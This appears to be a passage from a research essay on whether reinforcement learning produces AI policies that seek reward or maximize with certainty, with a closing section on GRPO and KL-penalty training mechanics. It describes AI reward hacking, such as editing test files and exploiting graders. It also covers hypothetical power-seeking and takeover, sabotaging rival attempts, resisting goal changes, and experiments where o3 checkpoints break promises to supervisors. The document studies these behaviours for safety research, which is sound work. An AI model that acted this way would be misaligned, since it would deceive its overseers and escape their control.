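A second prediction concerns the cause. It would fail only if the first prediction failed and researchers also ruled out imitation of AI stereotypes. To rule that out, they would have to replicate the result in a model that had never read about AI, show that it persisted after those stereotypes were reliably removed, or trace it convincingly to the dynamics of reinforcement learning alone.

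The third condition makes the main prediction less informative about capped returns. A coding agent could pick the highest-return action in every new situation by exploiting weak tests, and so pass the choice test without touching the reward signal. That result would refute neither Turner's prediction nor the certainty-seeking argument. However, 70% is a low threshold for the certainty-seeking argument, which requires an agent that still responds to the last fraction of a percent.

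Finding out why a model seeks reward may be harder than finding out whether it does. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) considers using honesty tests to tell whether a model values reward in itself or as a means to something else. The model it examines responded to nearly any question involving reward with long reasoning about what the testers wanted it to think, and that reasoning could support almost any interpretation.

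### Agents that search and agents that learn

The most obvious exceptions to Turner's view are agents that search for high-reward actions while they run, and these pass the mechanism test. Beren's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* calls this search direct optimization and contrasts it with amortized optimization, in which a system evaluates a function it learned earlier. The two are ends of a spectrum, and people seem to use both.

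A simple form of direct optimization is to have a language model write several answers and return the one that a grader scores highest. If one answer passes with probability p, at least one of n independent answers passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.9, three answers raise the success rate to 0.999. The combined system optimizes the score even if the language model doesn't, although it can't draw more answers than its programmer allowed.

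AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, is a harder case, and Turner and Gwern disagree about it. It uses a neural network to estimate how good a position is and a tree search to look ahead. Turner argues that the search relies on the network's learned estimates, which might track something that correlated with reward in the past, such as capturing pieces. Gwern answers that a long enough search reaches finished games, where the score is the actual result, and so corrects the network's mistakes. On this view, the network only reduces the amount of search needed.

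Each of them describes a different amount of search. A shallow search inherits the network's errors, which a search to the end of the game avoids. Turner suggests that the key factor is how much of the computation comes from search at run time. But whether AlphaZero pursues reward or winning hardly matters for the certainty-seeking argument, because the two coincide in chess and an agent that ranks its moves by the probability of either one satisfies the ranking premise.

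Other algorithms fall between these cases, so no single answer covers all of reinforcement learning. Q-learning trains a network to estimate the expected return of each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. This satisfies the ranking premise for estimated returns. But estimates that are off by 0.01 can't reliably separate an action worth 0.999 from one worth 0.9999, and the errors could be much larger in an unfamiliar situation.

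Gwern's other objection, which applies even within Turner's chosen scope, is that a model-free training algorithm can produce a policy that contains its own learning algorithm. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs, trained by policy gradient, learns to pull the left lever. If the experimenter then stops training and swaps the levers, the network keeps pulling left forever. If the network instead has memory and sees its past rewards, and the experimenter swaps the levers from time to time during training, it learns to track where the reward is. After a later swap, with its weights frozen, it pulls the wrong lever a few times and then switches to the other one.

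This is a good objection to the claim that policy gradients can't produce reward-sensitive agents. But Gwern also points out that, once the behaviour is learned, a one-line rule could replace it by repeating the last action if recent rewards are high enough and switching if they aren't. That rule passes the choice test on this task without comparing expected returns. The levers also give the agent no way to choose between reward and the task, since getting the reward is the task.

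An agent that tracks reward also need not care about the last fraction of a percent of it. A lever that gives a reward 99.9% of the time has about a 50% chance of doing so on 690 pulls in a row. An agent that switches levers after several failures would have no reason to leave it for one that gives a reward 99.99% of the time.

### What this means for a capped return

Suppose a coding agent has learned the heuristic "when the visible tests pass, submit". The agent submits whether the remaining chance of failure is 1% or 0.01%, because the rule doesn't represent that chance. It also skips a check that would improve its odds and has no downside, unless something in the situation triggers a habit of checking.

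The agent may well have a habit of checking its work. If running the tests twice paid off in training, it might run them twice everywhere, even where this achieves nothing. That is wasteful, but the agent stops after the second run. A heuristic such as "if unsure, check again" is less reassuring, because when the agent stops depends on what counts as unsure. It would stop at 99% confidence if the network's internal signal of doubt faded there, but if the signal never faded, it could keep checking without ever calculating an expected return. On Turner's view, training would have to instil endless checking, whereas the certainty-seeking argument treats it as the default.

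An agent of this kind is less able to take extreme measures. Seizing a building to protect a test result would take a long series of unfamiliar actions, each chosen for its effect on the result. Habits that training reinforced one situation at a time are unlikely to produce such a series unless some part of the network plans.

Developers also have some incentive to remove excess effort. If one agent picks a good colour for a shopfront in a few days, and another takes a year to find a shade that is 2% more appealing, most customers will want the quick one. This incentive applies only to excess effort that developers notice and pay for, so it wouldn't remove checks that seemed free.

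Turner concludes that designers should stop looking for objectives that would be safe to maximize and concentrate on the kind of thinking that training produces. A cap on the return is one attempt at such an objective. If he is right, the cap works by changing which attempts training reinforces and how strongly. It doesn't give the agent a stopping point, because the agent was never aiming at the return.

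### Maximizing something else

None of this shows that a trained policy isn't a maximizer. Suppose an agent has learned to plan towards making the visible tests pass. It edits the test file, but the grader runs a clean copy and the agent gets a return of 0. The agent has failed to maximize return, but it may be very good at maximizing the goal it learned. If it is 99.9% sure that the visible tests will pass and has resources to spare, the certainty-seeking argument applies fully, with "the visible tests pass" in place of the return.

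| What a coding agent has learned | Does the certainty-seeking argument apply, given the other four premises? |
|---|---|
| Submit when the visible tests pass | No, because the rule takes no account of the remaining risk |
| Plan so that the visible tests pass | Yes, to the visible tests |
| Plan so that the software works | Yes, to the software |
| Plan so that the recorded reward is high | Yes, to the record |

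Only the top row describes the kind of heuristic that blocks the argument. In the other rows, the agent ranks plans by their probability of success, which Turner's reasoning about reward doesn't rule out. Whether networks plan internally is a separate empirical question, and game-playing agents provide some evidence on it.

One of Turner's own arguments relies on an agent that plans. He says that an intelligent trash-collecting robot would refuse to press its reward button because it could foresee that pressing would change what it cares about, and then less trash would get put away. A robot that reasons this way has more than habits such as "grab the trash in view". It chooses actions for their effect on how much trash there will be, so it has the same kind of reason to resist anyone else who might change its goal. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarked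 that such an AI would probably want control of the button to keep its values from being updated. He called this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking, but it still gives people reason to worry about extreme measures.

Turner has since said that he doesn't expect policy networks by themselves to be agents in this sense. He expects the most important AIs to be systems that combine language models with tools and other software, with the models themselves acting as tools. That may be right, but his argument about reward doesn't establish it.

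A learned goal may also lack the reward's cap. Suppose the robot trains in ten-minute episodes and gets a reward of 1 if the room is clean at the end. It might learn the goal of having a clean room when the ten minutes are up, which is capped and has a deadline. It might equally learn the goal of putting as much trash in bins as possible, with no cap or deadline. Training would not favour either goal, because both would earn the full reward in every training room. But outside those rooms, a robot with the second goal could always put more resources towards it, even if it were certain about the trash it had already collected.

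## The view that outcome-based training produces policies that seek a high score

Changes in how developers train language models have led some researchers to expect the models to be more than collections of heuristics. A language model first learns to predict text and then usually to imitate example answers, with a target for every word. The reinforcement learning that followed used to rely mainly on human preferences. People compared answers, a second network learned to predict their choices, and the language model learned to write answers that this network rated highly. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reasoning models from 2024 onwards, such as OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, made heavy use of tasks whose results a program can check.

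The tasks include mathematics, code and science, and some are long: a coding agent might run hundreds of commands before it receives a single score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, states that leading laboratories are still scaling up reinforcement learning massively. Some researchers want to rely even less on human data. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a critical essay, quotes a proposal that agents connected to the world will find "no shortage of grounded signals" to use as reward.

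Outcome-based training reinforces whatever reasoning led to a good result, which can include reasoning about what the grader will accept. Imitation training gives no credit for that reasoning, because the example already contains the answer.

### Why a general motive might win

Højmark and colleagues suspect that outcome-based training is the main cause of reward-seeking, because tracking the grader reliably earns high reward under almost any reward function. Suppose a model trains on programming problems, mathematics questions and research reports. Copying expected outputs from a visible test file helps only with the programming, writing the final number where the checker reads it helps only with the mathematics, and citing many sources helps only with the reports. But finding out what is graded and achieving it helps with all three, so every kind of task can strengthen this strategy, and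 it may also help with a fourth kind that the model has never seen.

Habits can also lower a model's score when graders differ. If one grader rewards thorough explanations and another deducts points for length, a model that always explains at length will lose points with the second. A model that infers which grader is scoring it can adapt, if the task gives enough clues.

Long tasks add pressure to plan. Two hundred steps into a project, an agent will probably face a combination of files and errors that it never met in training, and habits that suit each situation separately may not be enough to finish the project. An agent that aims for an outcome can choose each step by whether it brings that outcome closer. This is a reason to expect planning towards some outcome, but aiming for working software would help the agent plan as well as aiming for a high grade would.

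The rest of the argument has the same problem. The strategy "work out what the user wants and do it" is also useful in every environment, and it earns as much as score-seeking wherever the grader is accurate. The generality of score-seeking is therefore a reason to expect it over narrow habits, but not over doing the task. If scores run from 0 to 1, graders make exploitable mistakes on 2% of tasks, and a policy that does the task scores zero on those, a perfect score-seeker can earn at most 0.02 more on average.

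A small reward advantage can still affect what a policy learns over a long training run. Geodesic models a policy that can attempt tasks honestly, with an average reward of 0.8, or use a hack that always earns 1. If the policy starts out unlikely to use the hack, it learns honest work first but shifts to the hack with enough further training. This shows why a favourable start might not protect a policy permanently when cheating earns more than the best honest work. The result doesn't show that the policy would look for other hacks, because the hack in this model is a single action.

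### A toy model of how reward-seeking could spread

*Physics of RL* turns the generality argument into a small mathematical model. It sorts each attempt at a task into one of two groups, according to whether the policy reasons about wanting reward and acts on that reasoning. In a single environment,

expected reward = p × S + (1 − p) × L.

Here p is the probability that an attempt involves reward-seeking. S, the reward-seeking skill, is the average reward when it does, and L, the local skill, is the average reward when it doesn't. The model describes each of these three numbers by its log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of something happening divided by the chance of its not happening. Call the log-odds z for p, x for S and y for L. Moving them in the direction that raises expected reward gives

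dz/dt = p(1 − p)(S − L)

dx/dt = a × p × S(1 − S)

dy/dt = b × (1 − p) × L(1 − L).

The left-hand sides are rates of change over training. The constants a and b, which the post calls learnabilities, set how quickly each skill improves. Reward-seeking becomes more common while S is greater than L, and each skill improves only as often as the policy uses it.

In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts with an advantage and the heuristics improve slowly. It can also win without an early advantage if it improves fast enough to overtake them. But a rare strategy gets little practice. Suppose a and b are both 1, and the policy seeks reward on 1% of attempts, succeeding on 90% of those and on 50% of the attempts where it uses its heuristics. The log-odds that the heuristics succeed then rise about 60 times as fast as the log-odds that the policy seeks reward. By the time the heuristics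 also succeed 90% of the time, the share of attempts on which the policy seeks reward, p, has risen only to about 1.02%, and reward-seeking no longer has an advantage.

More environments can reverse this result. In the model, practice in one environment can carry over to the others. If there are N identical environments and a share c of each improvement transfers between any two, improvement speeds up by a factor of 1 + (N − 1)c. Suppose reward-seeking and the skill of doing it transfer completely, while heuristics don't transfer at all. With 1,000 environments, reward-seeking and the skill of doing it both grow 1,000 times as fast, and the heuristics improve no faster. The log-odds of reward-seeking then initially rise about 16 times as fast as those of the heuristics succeeding, and reward-seeking takes over before the heuristics can catch up. While p is small, the outcome depends on N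 × p, so if p starts at 0.1% instead of 1%, the same outcome requires about ten times as many environments.

The post also simulates environments that differ from each other, with less transfer between those further apart and random variation in starting probabilities and learning speeds. The simulations use between 1 and 10,000 environments to find the smallest number at which reward-seeking becomes common. The overall pattern is the same, assuming that reward-seeking has an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the heuristics.

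The model's conclusion depends mostly on these assumptions. In the model, everything other than reward-seeking forms one group, whose success is labeled "local skill". But that group includes a general intention to do the task well, which might transfer just as well as reward-seeking. A commenter under *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic probably generalizes well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. If L also transfers, additional environments speed up both reward-seeking and its alternatives, and may give reward-seeking no advantage.

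The two skills are also separate in the model, so getting better at programming through heuristics doesn't make a reward-seeker better at programming. The post calls this probably quite unrealistic and suggests that allowing such transfer would help reward-seeking. The model also includes no penalty for the extra reasoning, although some training setups penalize long answers. The post advises against taking the details too seriously.

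The cap on the return affects the model through S − L. Both skills can approach a perfect reward, and once both are close to it, S − L is tiny and p barely changes. The model therefore explains how reward-seeking might spread while some attempts still fail, but not what a reward-seeker would do about its last 0.1% chance of failure.

In the post's model, reward-seeking means only that the policy thinks about how it will be graded and acts on those thoughts, so it can lead to good or bad behaviour. An agent rewarded for a user's heart rate, sleep and step count might tamper with its own reward signal, force the user to exercise forever or suggest good routines. The post's author says that even suggesting good routines is consistent with reward-seeking.

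### Reward is only one thing a policy might seek

Even if training favors a simple, general motive, that motive need not target reward. In January 2026 Alex Mallen of Redwood Research described a wider family of "fitness-seekers", policies that seek to be selected by training and deployment, or seek something closely tied to causing that selection. He puts seeking a high score from the grader in the same category as seeking reward, because the two are similar enough. A habit of hardcoding answers to faulty tests doesn't make a policy a fitness-seeker, because the habit is just a trick that happened to work.

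The members of the family differ in whether the thing they want has a cap.

| What the policy wants | Is it capped under pass-or-fail grading? |
|---|---|
| Reward on the current episode | Yes, at 1 |
| A high return on the current action | Yes, at 1 |
| Influence through deployment | Not necessarily, since a deployed policy could gain more influence or keep it longer |

When the only reward comes at the end of an episode, the return on every action equals the final grade, so policies that seek either of the first two things in the table behave identically. They can behave differently when actions within an episode receive different rewards. Mallen thinks a policy that seeks only the return on its current action might be less likely to take over, because a takeover requires more than one action and the policy's separate actions might not work together.

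Even with a cap on reward, a policy that seeks as much reinforcement of its actions as possible could still gain from the failure of other attempts after getting a perfect score itself. In the training method of Li and colleagues, which compares each attempt with fifteen others, reinforcement reaches its maximum of 1 only if the attempt passes and all the others fail. Mallen lists a policy of this kind, which seeks a higher reward than the other attempts receive, and notes that training would favour one that found a way to sabotage them.

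He also considers training methods that limit how much the probability of an action can change in one step, often to around 20%. Past that limit, extra return adds no reinforcement. He suggests that such training might produce a policy that maximizes the expected value of u(return), where u is a function with a ceiling. The ceiling would limit the influence of enormous rewards on the policy. It makes no difference when the return is pass-or-fail, because u then takes only two values and its expected value still rises with the probability of success.

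A policy that seeks influence through deployment may give up reward to get it. For example, it might pass up a chance to cheat if cheating would lead its developers to withdraw it. Mallen thinks such a policy could emerge when developers find and remove policies that openly seek reward. If its aim were modest, such as helping to review code alongside other AIs, there would be something close to a cap on what it could gain. But it might instead aim to protect its influence indefinitely, and then it could still have something to gain even with nearly complete control.

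Mallen argues that fitness-seekers have one advantage over schemers. A schemer has to reason that selection is only a means to its long-term aim, but training never uses this extra reasoning, so it might fade and leave a policy that pursues selection for its own sake. This argument compares how likely two kinds of single-minded policy are, and Mallen says it is far from certain that training will produce fitness-seekers at all.

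### The compression objection

Score-seeking may be less simple than defenders of the generality argument often claim. "Get a high score" is a short instruction, but a policy also has to know how to get one in each environment. If that takes just as much knowledge as the best bundle of heuristics, adding a desire for the score makes the policy more complicated than the bundle, and there is no reason to expect training to favor it.

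Suppose a policy's complexity is measured in arbitrary units. For 1,000 environments, a bundle of heuristics might need 50 units per environment, or 50,000 in total. A score-seeker might need 200 units for the motive and its associated reasoning, plus k units per environment for the facts it can't work out for itself. If k is also 50, the score-seeker needs 50,200 units, and the motive only adds complexity. If k is 5, it needs only 5,200. So the objection depends on how much useful behaviour a policy can derive from wanting a high score.

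A language model could plausibly work out a lot about how to score well. It has read about unit tests, marking schemes and what examiners look for, and even Turner now accepts that a pretrained model has the concept of reward from the start. Given an unfamiliar checker, it might work out what the checker will accept by reasoning for a few sentences. But it has also read a great deal about doing tasks properly, so a general intention to do the task could help it just as much.

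A policy's size is also distinct from the compute needed to run it. A score-seeker that reasons from scratch about what the grader rewards uses part of every answer to do so, whereas a learned habit skips that reasoning. If training penalizes length, it might first reinforce reasoning about the grader and then favour habits that store the conclusions. Mallen allows that a policy could store most of its reasoning and still act as though it were seeking return. Its behaviour would then differ from that of a score-seeker that reasons from scratch only in situations for which it had no stored answer.

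One commenter under *Physics of RL* argues that if skill is hard to acquire and reward-seeking makes it easier to acquire in many environments, training should reach reward-seeking even from a very low starting probability. But if reward-seeking depends on having the local skill anyway, the commenter concludes that its benefits don't outweigh its drawbacks. This seems a better way to frame the question than arguing over which motive is shorter to describe.

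### What would decide between them

The most direct experiment would measure how well reward-seeking transfers between environments. *Physics of RL* proposes choosing a set of environments where reasoning about reward gives an advantage, then fine-tuning a language model to reason this way some of the time. Researchers would train a copy of the model on each environment and measure how far reward-seeking and heuristics spread to the others. They would also train copies on larger sets to see whether reward-seeking needs less initial fine-tuning when the environments are more varied. If reward-seeking transfers no better than heuristics, the case for a general motive would be much weaker.

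Some evidence that policies learn to pursue particular features, rather than a high score in general, comes from maze experiments. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, in one or two stages. The reward was 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step, so the return couldn't exceed 1. They then put each agent in mazes with pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar, and recorded which it reached first. The choices were fairly consistent, and scores fitted to some pairs predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the others.

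What the agents pursued depended heavily on features, and shape usually mattered more than colour. Values from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the new goal didn't have. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training always leaves a policy aiming at whatever currently earns reward. But each stage had one fixed goal, and the agents saw only an image of the maze, which contained no information about a grader. Finding out what earned reward was never a useful skill, so the experiment provides little evidence about training with many different graders.

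Language models allow a more revealing test, because researchers can change what a model believes about its grader. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in Python) and users who prefer loops, and the other swapped those preferences. If each copy writes in the style its grader rewards, beliefs about grading are affecting the code. Changing only the grader's preference had given unclear results, because models tended to assume that everyone else shared it.

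The researchers applied this to four checkpoints, or copies saved at different points, from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to follow the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or European law grew during the run. The growth was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others. The results changed much less when the conflict was between two of the other authorities.

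Another test made honesty conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and breaking the promise let it finish. When documents said that the grader rewards task completion and the leadership wants honesty, a late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. When the preferences were reversed, it broke its promise 9% of the time. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

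This is better evidence for score-seeking than a high score or a successful cheat, because there is no obvious reason for a narrow habit to change when the model's belief about the grader does. But it comes from one training run on a limited set of tasks, and Højmark and colleagues stress that reward-seeking can depend on context. Their test also can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else.

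Redwood Research describes a different experiment that could help with part of that problem. In "honest tests", developers truthfully offer an AI control over its own training in an isolated container. A policy that seeks reward on the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, even if its developers then decide not to deploy it, while one that seeks influence should decline. The test only works if the AI believes the offer, and training it on such tests might teach it not to. An AI whose preferences are this easy to satisfy might also be a candidate for satiation, which Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends.

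None of these tests measures how strongly a score-seeker responds to small differences in probability when a high score is already almost certain, but the belief test could be adapted to do so. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that a grader accepts comprehensions 99.99% of the time and loops 99.9% of the time, and teach another copy the reverse. A strict maximizer would use the style with the higher acceptance rate, even though the gain is only 0.09 percentage points. A policy for which 99.9% is high enough would keep writing code as it did before.

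## What training still rewards when success is almost certain

A policy might learn to respond to the difference between a 99.9% and a 99.99% chance of success if training rewarded it for that difference. Outcome-based training does reward it, but very weakly. The arithmetic is easiest for a policy with one task and one adjustable number, θ, which sets its probability of success:

p = sigmoid(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)).

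θ is the log-odds of success, so 0 means 50%, 4.6 means 99% and 9.2 means 99.99%. With rewards of 0 and 1, the expected return is p, and the policy gradient moves θ in proportion to the slope of p. That slope is e^(−θ) / (1 + e^(−θ))². Since 1 − p equals e^(−θ) / (1 + e^(−θ)), it simplifies to

dp/dθ = p(1 − p).

The slope is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.0099 when p is 0.99, and about 0.0001 when p is 0.9999.

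Progress slows even faster than these numbers suggest. Training moves θ at a rate of p(1 − p), and a small change in θ changes p by only p(1 − p) times as much. If training follows the exact gradient, getting from 90% to 99% takes about 95 units of training time. Getting from there to 99.9% takes another 905, and getting to 99.99% takes another 9,005. The gradient never reaches zero, so training always favors a higher success rate, but each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes about ten times as much training as the one before.

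In a real network, many tasks compete to change the same weights. Suppose a batch contains 90 tasks that the policy solves 99.9% of the time and ten that it solves half the time. If we measure each task's push on the weights by p(1 − p), where p is its success rate, the 90 nearly solved tasks supply only about 3.5% of the total.

The little pressure that remains may depend more on the grader than on the task. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that graders for mathematics can misread answers and that unit tests are always incomplete. If a grader wrongly rejects one correct answer in 1,000, a policy that always solves the problem has a measured success rate of 99.9%. It can raise that rate only by writing its answers in a form that the grader reads correctly.

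### Groups in which every attempt succeeds

The best-known method that compares attempts at the same task, as Li and colleagues did, is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). It subtracts the average reward of a group of G attempts from each attempt's reward, so a group teaches nothing if all its attempts get the same reward. The chance that all G attempts succeed is p^G, and the chance that all fail is (1 − p)^G, so a group contains both successes and failures with probability

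1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Success rate p | Slope p(1 − p) | Chance that a group of eight is mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 99% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 57% |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 7.7% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.8% |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.08% |

Comparing G attempts at the same task leaves the average pressure at p(1 − p), apart from a constant factor of (G − 1)/G. But near the cap, this pressure comes only from the rare groups of attempts that include a failure. If a run samples a task twenty times, with eight attempts each time and a success rate of 99.9%, there is only about a 15% chance that any attempt fails. If none does, the rewards are identical to those of a policy that never fails.

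Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call groups with identical rewards silent. They calculated that 44% of 215,608 mathematics problems would produce a silent group at G = 8, based on 64 attempts at each problem by the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Some of these problems were too hard rather than too easy. The model solved 7.2% of the full set on every attempt and never solved 4.0%. In a simulation of 6,000 tasks with starting difficulties drawn from the same data, the share of silent groups rose towards 100% as the policy mastered the tasks.

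Real training runs also produce many silent groups. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) reports that, over the first 200 training steps, about 34% of groups were mixed for the smallest of three Qwen3 language models and 44% to 49% for the two larger ones. With larger models, every attempt had succeeded in more of the silent groups.

### Why a rare failure counts for more

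GRPO also divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is √(k(G − k))/G when k of G attempts succeed. If seven of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The failure's difference of −0.875 becomes a weight of −2.65, and each success's difference of +0.125 becomes a weight of +0.38. In an evenly split group, each failure would have a weight of −1 and each success +1, so the lone failure counts more than two and a half times as much as each failure in that group.

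For very large groups, Mroueh (2025) derives a weight of √(p/(1 − p)) for each failure in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, which is about 10 at a 99% success rate and 100 at 99.99%. The average push on θ becomes √(p(1 − p)), which at 99.99% is 0.01 instead of 0.0001. Bay and Yearick, building on earlier work, explain that the division changes what training maximizes from p to 2 arcsin √p. On that scale, going from 99% to 99.99% covers about 6% of the distance between certain failure and certain success, rather than 1%.

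In practice, groups are too small for most of this effect to appear. In a group of eight, a failure's weight can't exceed √7, or about 2.65, however rare failures are. Near the cap, dividing by the standard deviation roughly triples the average push, but the push still shrinks in proportion to the failure rate. At a 99.99% success rate, the average push is about 0.00026 with the division and 0.00009 without it. Some developers leave the division out, as in the variant Dr. GRPO.

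### Dropping the tasks a policy has mastered

Silent groups waste computing power, so developers have looked for ways to avoid them. *DAPO* (2025) describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that uses a method called dynamic sampling. The system makes 16 attempts at each task, discards the task from the current batch if all succeed or all fail, and keeps sampling other tasks until the batch is full. Adding this step raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%.

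Discarding a group with no reward signal removes no training pressure, and the same task can come back later. But other tasks take its place, which shifts training towards problems the policy sometimes fails. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes dynamic sampling for this reason, arguing that it concentrates training on a narrow band of medium difficulty.

Other recipes remove solved tasks for good. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) drops any task with a success rate of at least 90% from later passes through the data. *ReNCE* (2026) permanently drops tasks above 80%, and in each batch uses only tasks where at least half the attempts failed. With groups of eight attempts, a policy that succeeds 99% of the time would fail at least half of them in fewer than one in a million groups. Under these recipes, training rarely puts direct pressure on a policy to improve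 from 99% to 99.9% on a task, because the task has usually been removed by then.

Several newer methods choose tasks before the policy attempts them. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) estimates each task's difficulty and skips those that look too easy or too hard. *LEEPS* (2026) looks for tasks whose outcome is still uncertain, and *Where Groups Split* (2026) predicts which tasks will produce mixed groups.

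Some developers instead try to make fewer groups silent, or to learn from the silent ones. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), which describes training at the scale of a hundred billion parameters, reduced the rate of silent groups by 17% by having the model explore more widely. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes RL-ZVP, a method that gives silent groups a training signal based on how uncertain the model was about each token, or piece of text. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) also provides some evidence against dynamic sampling. Accuracy peaked around step 75, and after that, training with dynamic sampling did worse than training without it.

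So training near the cap depends on choices that developers could reverse. *DAPO* reports that the largest laboratories conceal key details of their training, so it is also hard to know what they do.

### Where a KL penalty stops training

Some training recipes include a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the model it started from. The penalty is a constant, β, times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With this penalty, training can settle on a policy that is not certain to succeed.

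Suppose the starting model succeeds with probability p₀. Part of the divergence comes from moving the overall success rate from p₀ to p. The rest comes from changing the relative probabilities of different successful answers, or of different failed ones. The expected return depends only on p, so a policy that reshuffles its successful answers pays a penalty and gains nothing. The best policy therefore leaves their relative probabilities alone and chooses p to maximize

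p − β × [p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))].

At the maximum the slope of this expression is zero, which gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + 1/β.

The optimum multiplies the starting odds of success by exp(1/β). A model with a 20% success rate has odds of 0.25. If β is 0.5, the odds grow by a factor of about 7.4, to 1.85, and the success rate rises to about 65%. If β is 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of about 22,000, and the success rate rises to about 99.98%.

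Because the successful answers keep their relative probabilities, the penalty also limits how much training can promote an unusual way of succeeding. If training raises a model's success rate from 20% to almost 100%, each successful answer becomes about five times as likely. If one in a billion of the model's original answers succeeded by a drastic method, about five in a billion would do so afterwards. Training without the penalty doesn't guarantee this limit. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as rapidly collapsing a model's varied answers into a narrow set of high-reward behaviours.

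The size of β also determines how much the optimum depends on small differences in pass rate near 100%. Suppose one answer passes 99.9% of the time and another 99.99%. The optimum multiplies the probability of the safer answer, relative to the other, by exp(0.0009/β). If β is 0.1, that factor is only 1.009. But *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) describes a constant β of 0.001 as the current standard, and at that value the factor is about 2.5. With a penalty that small, a policy trained to the optimum would respond noticeably to very small differences in risk.

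Dividing by the standard deviation weakens the penalty's relative effect even further near the cap, because it magnifies the reward signal but not the penalty. Mroueh analyses an idealized version of GRPO that finds the best policy in each round and uses its success rate to set the weights for the next. Starting from 20% with β at 0.5, his formula gives a success rate of about 97% after one round and over 99.99% after two. Without the division, the rate would stop at 65%. Successful answers still keep their original probabilities relative to one another.

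Real training can fall far short of these optima. Mroueh trained a small language model on school mathematics problems with β at 0.1. After one pass through the data, its average success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%, but it barely improved on questions it had never solved at the start.

Recent recipes differ on whether to use the KL penalty. *DAPO* omits it, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. *Anti-Length Shift* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows *DAPO* in omitting it from its basic setup. *EmoGavel* (2026) and *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) keep it.

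Where developers keep the penalty, it can be the only thing that changes the model on a saturated task. For example, if a model correctly refuses a harmful request eight times out of eight, the rewards cancel out and only the penalty is left. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examined 190 mathematics problems that a model had either always or never solved in 512 attempts, and found that the penalty dominated the updates on them. On the problems the model always solved, training was therefore keeping it near its starting behaviour rather than making it more certain to succeed.

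### Training with random rewards, or none

If reinforcement learning mainly amplifies what a model already does, its effects should depend heavily on the starting model. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probe with Participation Trophies* using random rewards, which contain no information about which answers are correct. They trained two snapshots of the language model OLMo-2 on the same answers with the same random rewards. One snapshot was from the end of the model's general pretraining, and the other was from shortly after it began training on more task-focused text.

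Training on answers written by the earlier snapshot raised that snapshot's accuracy on invented mathematics problems by an average of 0.6 percentage points over 16 runs, and the later snapshot's by 4.5 points. The later snapshot's best run went from 13.5% to 80%. Another snapshot was trained on strings of random tokens. Its accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but never exceeded 23% without the instruction.

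The best runs are much more impressive than the averages, and researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that the models had seen the test problems before, although that can't fully explain gains on newly invented problems. Another is that GRPO's limit on the size of each update favours behaviour that is already likely. Whatever the cause, the two snapshots had the same answers and rewards, so the difference between them must come from what they could already do.

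When a model never succeeds, there is no successful behavior for reward to reinforce. Prakash and Buvanesh trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to find a path through a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten nodes each. It found no correct paths before training or after training with any of four methods, three of which should have helped with rare rewards. Mixing in easier networks, with five branches of five nodes, let it learn the hard task without changing the training algorithm. Easier networks with only two branches didn't help, because the model learned to try two branches and then commit to an answer.

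Training only weakly reinforces a rare strategy, even one that would succeed, because the push towards it is its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a policy's average reward is 0.99 and it has a one-in-a-million chance of trying a method that always works. The push towards that method is 0.000001 × 0.01, or one part in a hundred million. Shang and colleagues show in a simplified model that rare answers matter this little even if training uses exact gradients instead of samples. Training would barely reinforce an extreme measure that raised the success rate from 99% to 100%, since the measure would be rare and would gain very little.

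### Habits that carry over from harder tasks

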